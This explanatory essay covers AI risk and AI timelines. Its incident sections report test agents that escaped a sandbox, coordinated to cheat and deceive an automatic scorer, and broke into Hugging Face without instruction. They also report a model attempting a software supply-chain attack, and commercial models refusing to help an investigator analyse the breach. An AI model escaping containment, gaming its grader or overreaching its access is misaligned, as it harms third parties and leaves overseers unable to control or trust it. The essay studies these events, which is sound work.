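Armies and governments have killed millions of people using ordinary human intelligence, because they could organise so many people. AI no cleverer than a skilled person might be just as dangerous if somebody ran enough copies of it. One commenter on *For the Record* argued that the first human-level AIs would probably work much faster than people, and that this advantage would be enough by itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human experts take years to train and nobody can copy them, whereas a company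 can copy an AI as often as its computing power allows.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI that matches a skilled office worker and thinks five times as fast. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so in one year the copies do:

100,000 × 5 × 8,760 / 2,000 ≈ 2.2 million person-years of work

That is roughly the workforce of Walmart, the world's largest private employer. The copies could also coordinate better than Walmart's staff, since one that found a password could send it to all the others within seconds.

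But person-years measure effort, and more effort doesn't always finish a project sooner. It's easy to divide a search of a million files for security flaws among 100,000 copies, but hard to divide a project whose steps have to happen in order. If such a project would take one person ten years, a single copy could finish it in about five and a half months, and the other 99,999 might not shorten that at all. Copies also tend to share the same blind spots.

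The cost of computing power limits how many agents most criminals could run. In a recent British hacking test, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. At that rate, about $11 an hour, 100,000 copies would cost about $9.6 billion a year. Each person-year of work would cost less than $4,400, but few criminals could afford the total. With $1 million, they could run about ten copies for a year, which at the assumed speed would still do some 230 person-years of work. Only a large company or a government could pay for all 100,000, unless the agents took control of somebody else's chips.

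Physical work would slow agents down even more. They might design a factory in an afternoon, but its concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength. They could pay or trick people into building it, but those people would work at human speed and might become suspicious. The agents' speed and numbers therefore matter most in attacks on computers, which also provide the best evidence about dangerous agents.

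### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face might have answers to the test, and got in with the help of login details that its users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands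 on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's data sets, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these programs to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. One agent started the board after deciding that its task could not be solved legitimately. Another found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents were using that method within hours.

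The agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task in the test. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers that clearly came from cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer. Some agreed to end their own runs early so the others could learn how the scorer worked.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal data sets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside investigators. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling the attack "very weird and unprecedented". Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*,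 notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Experts disagree about what the incident shows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Booth that if OpenAI couldn't contain this model, people should worry about much more powerful ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, put more of the blame on the sandbox. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and said this one was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, which she used to audit, often have no physical connection to the internet. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and denies that some 17,600 recorded actions show a rogue AI.

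Khlaaf convincingly explains how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company, which nobody had told them to do. Still, they weren't trying to take over the world or even to survive, since some gave up their own runs. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they went to great lengths to deceive the scorer. The incident is good evidence for a narrower worry, that agents trained to be persistent may seize other people's computers when this helps them finish a task. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour, but the outside investigators couldn't check this because OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

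The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later disclosed another case, in which agents in one of its own tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI traced part of this to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had tried to tamper with software that other people would go on to use (a software supply-chain attack). In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

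### The hardened network

Better defences might have stopped the July agents, but newer models can get past some very good ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. AISI told each agent to take control of the company's research systems and gave it no advice on how.

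| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row weren't just luck. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving them. Both successful models also did original research, forming hypotheses about the network's defences, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its earlier networks.

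Zorz lists important limits on these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. A setup error let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the agents might have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

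The missing defenders could make the biggest difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by human testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The testers got into both. The water facility quickly spotted and isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. An agent that needs 15 hours inside a network would probably have failed at the water facility but might well have succeeded at the government organisation.

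Low costs would help an attacker get past good defences by making many attempts. $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts at $168 each, and if defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, about 60 would still succeed. But the attacker's odds would get worse over time, because each failed attempt could reveal a flaw for defenders to fix everywhere. Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the July attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the leading commercial models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open Chinese model instead.

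Current agents still have limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. The pace of improvement is more worrying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network in November. The institute's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

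Breaking into one company's network is far from a catastrophe. To kill large numbers of people, agents would probably have to disable power, water or hospitals in many places at once and keep them out of action for weeks. Thousands of copies of an agent could exploit the same flaw at once, while repair crews have to visit damaged sites one by one. But operators can run much of this equipment by hand, and no test has shown that agents could keep it out of action.

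### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any attack, through what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. This requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people because they depend on people. Voting and shopping give people some direct control, but it may matter even more that companies need workers and customers, and that states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

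AI could remove that dependence. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much they could harm those followers. AI could keep spreading an ideology even after it had ruined everyone who believed it.

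In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while labour's share falls to 6 per cent. Total pay would stay the same, so workers wouldn't be poorer at first, but their pay would buy only 6 per cent of what the economy produces instead of 60. Businesses would have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford food or housing.

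People would surely notice some of this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing may not be enough, because the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion. A government that tried to protect jobs would face richer lobbyists every year. It also would not be enough for each AI to do what its owner wants. Every company's AI could help it cut its wage bill as instructed, even though the workers losing their wages are other companies' customers.

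*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is weak because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new governments or bans long before people lost that influence, and any of these could slow AI down.

Losing a job doesn't always mean losing influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote and own property. If everyone owned a share of the AI economy, people might keep much of their power, but they would have to get those shares while they still had enough influence to demand them. Retired people are also protected because younger workers expect to retire one day, and AI could take that protection away.

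How far gradual disempowerment could go also depends on how good AI becomes. Companies can replace people with AI that does the job about as well for less money, even if it isn't superhuman. But to disempower most people, AI would have to do nearly every job. If AI stalled near its present level, companies would still need people for physical work and for judgement that no computer can check, so most people would keep some bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger mainly if AI gets close to human level at nearly all kinds of work, even if it never goes much further.

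### Would there be time to respond?

Optimists expect weaker systems to cause smaller disasters first, and people to learn from them. The Hugging Face attack fits the first part of this view, since it was public and alarming, killed nobody, and involved a model far short of superhuman. But OpenAI's own timeline shows how easily people can miss a warning.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
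|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI shut down that copy of the service, then resumed testing on 7 July |
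| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, a week after the attack had ended |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. An employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, so outsiders got their first big warning well after insiders did.

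The government's response has been slower and weaker. State laws in California and New York require companies to report a serious incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they cited the incident as an example, although they had drafted the bill before Hugging Face disclosed it. But the bill requires reports only of events outside "structured testing", so it might not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test. In October, federal agencies published detailed advice on securing sandboxes, but it is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber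 controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The less hopeful view is that people could lose control of AI, with no way to regain it, before superintelligence exists. Another commenter on *For the Record* thought that forecasts should focus on this point of no return, and that AI could probably reach it with much less ability than superintelligence requires. The commenter who stressed speed suggested that human-level AIs might put off building a superintelligence because they couldn't be sure of controlling it either. People could then lose control years before a superintelligence existed.

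For this to happen through force, the agents would have to keep running against people's wishes. The July agents couldn't have done so for long, because they ran on OpenAI's chips and OpenAI shut them down. Agents that spread to stolen computers would be harder to stop, but they would still depend on people to run power stations and make new chips. Until robots can do that work, agents no smarter than people would have trouble surviving a war with them.

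A point of no return is easier to imagine if people depend on the agents. Shutting down agents that run hospitals, banks and the electricity supply could kill people, so a government might hesitate even after a clear warning. People could become this dependent on AI no more intelligent than the staff it replaced, and the dependence would get harder to reverse as those staff retired or lost their skills. The time people have to respond therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, which AI may already be speeding up by contributing to research, and partly on whether people can still manage without it.

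## What do researchers and forecasters expect, and how well have they predicted?

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because they disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey closest to the question of current architectures. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, it asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. They answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and "current approaches" is open to interpretation. Patel, for example, could answer "unlikely" and still expect superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will help fix the weaknesses of today's models.

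### Dates for different milestones

The survey medians below come from Sarma and colleagues, and the panel medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports the forecast by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports the one by his co-founder, Shane Legg. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), published by the group behind *AI 2027*.

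| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
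| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Clark | AI that can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |

The median forecasts for machines that outperform people at every task and for the automation of all labour are 69 years apart, although such machines could presumably do every job. Automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which may explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that question wording can also shift answers about a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

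Clark and the panel could both be right, because AI might build its own successors and still do worse than the best human judges or negotiators. Falling short in just one such occupation would delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before that autumn's proofs.

Few forecasters estimate how long takeoff would last. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports their median estimates of the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which are about one year for Daniel Kokotajlo and about two for Eli Lifland. Although they work together and use the same model, only Kokotajlo clearly expects a fast takeoff.

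More facts may not settle such disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about the risk of human extinction rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on the state of the technology, but not on how fast AI would improve or whether people could recover from a failure.

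### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent warning of a fast takeoff is a paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026. Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contributed to it. They argue that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months.

Their best evidence of automation comes from Anthropic. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

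Their most specific forecast, which they call tentative, is that AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every three months since 2024. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Five doublings would take until mid-2027 at the recent pace, or until the end of 2028 at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. The forecast could therefore hold even if growth slows somewhat, but it assumes that METR's well-defined tasks resemble research and that succeeding half the time is good enough.

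Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research, but they also acknowledge that shortages of chips or data could slow everything down.

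Chan and colleagues fear that an explosion would leave too little time to adapt, weaken human control over AI, and let one company or state overpower the institutions that restrain it. They want governments to require reports on how much research AI does and prepare ways to limit or pause it. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and some saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

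### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged their factories around many small motors. They expect AI to spread in the same way, because companies have to turn models into reliable products and customers have to change how they work.

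They also doubt that AI can become strongly superhuman at everything that matters. For example, they predict that it won't do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections, where much of the uncertainty can't be removed.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a weaker argument against a feedback loop inside an AI company, because the company can start using its own model as soon as training ends. Anthropic's staff, for example, handed most of their coding to Claude in little more than a year.

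Kapoor's newer work addresses the loop more directly. In the July 2026 study he helped run, agents carried out hundreds of experiments but didn't abandon ideas that weren't working. Salvaggio (2026) builds on that result in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing, like Trammell, that copies of the same model don't produce enough variety. This is a weakness in current agents, but better training might fix it.

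### Two arguments against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that a long period of accelerating growth will leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

Good's argument gives some reason to think that a better designer can build a better machine, but not that the improvements will stay large. If the first new generation is 10 per cent better than its predecessor, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, AI would never get beyond 2.7 times its starting level.

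Thorstad expects gains to shrink because ideas get harder to find and slow steps hold up fast ones. He points out that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess.

The chess example depends on how skill is measured. Each 400-point rise in a player's rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. The objection that gains shrink is stronger, but the growth equation already includes it as β, and the published estimates don't settle whether β outweighs λ. Naam has since argued from data that the loop is still much too weak. A fast takeoff also requires less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, because a burst of progress could take AI past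 human ability within a year and then fade.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) makes a related argument using simulations in which a more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. An agent that deliberately picks a useful idea 90 per cent of the time can progress at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time, if both otherwise choose at random. When tests took 100 times as long, even an agent that always picked a useful idea needed about 95 times as long to finish.

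The model assumes that greater intelligence doesn't lead to quicker tests, but good researchers often save time by finding them. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital. Even a ninefold speed-up could be enough for a fast takeoff.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters have recently mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

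| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
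| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

These misses are related. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, so a single wrong guess made several of them too low. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise when they keep doubling. A score of 2 per cent reaches 32 per cent after four doublings, but would reach only 10 per cent if it gained 2 points each time.

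Some sceptics underestimated AI's recent progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

Cautious forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would also be the case shortly before a takeoff that began inside laboratories.

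Bold predictions about jobs and general intelligence have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August and marked four as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site is anonymous and chose especially bold predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

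### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually specific forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario predicted that a model would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. Revenue, however, grew faster than they expected. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

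In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the takeoff would start later and take longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group adopted a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain over normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the gain doubles every six months, their speed over the next two years rises to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times normal. Halving today's gain would delay each of these speeds by only six months, so the doubling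 time matters much more than the starting point.

METR's report on Anthropic then brought the forecasts back to 2027. By the group's calculation, AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. This calculation relies on an estimate whose best evidence Anthropic removed. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year starts from the same estimate, so the two forecasts don't independently support each other. The scenario didn't predict a takeoff before 2027, so its record so far doesn't test that prediction.

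### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks may still be right about takeoff speed. Suppose someone expected human-level AI in 2035 and superhuman AI in 2040. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 instead, that mistake doesn't show whether superhuman AI will take another five years or one.

The two steps also depend on different things. Recent progress has come from human researchers, new training methods and fast-growing budgets. The speed of a software explosion would depend on r and on how many experiments AI researchers could run with the chips available. Reaching human level early could slow the next step, because companies would own fewer chips than if they reached it later.

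The record weakens some arguments against a fast takeoff. Some people dismissed the idea because they expected AI to need decades to do original mathematics or to write most of a laboratory's code, and that reason no longer holds.

### Incentives

Company forecasts deserve some suspicion because investors pay more for a company when they expect more from it. Salvaggio points out that METR published its estimate shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. That valuation is easier to justify if buyers think AI will soon improve itself. Companies can also publish an impressive result while keeping the evidence secret for commercial reasons, which makes exaggeration hard to detect.

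But not all the incentives encourage hype. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contributed to the September paper in a personal capacity and called for closer supervision of their own industry. Well-known sceptics also have reputations at stake, and may be slow to admit that AI has passed a limit they predicted.

Company leaders also see new models months before release, which probably helps explain why Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. This advantage over outsiders is greatest for the next model or two, so their good record over 18 months is weak evidence that they can predict when superintelligence will arrive or how quickly AI will reach it.
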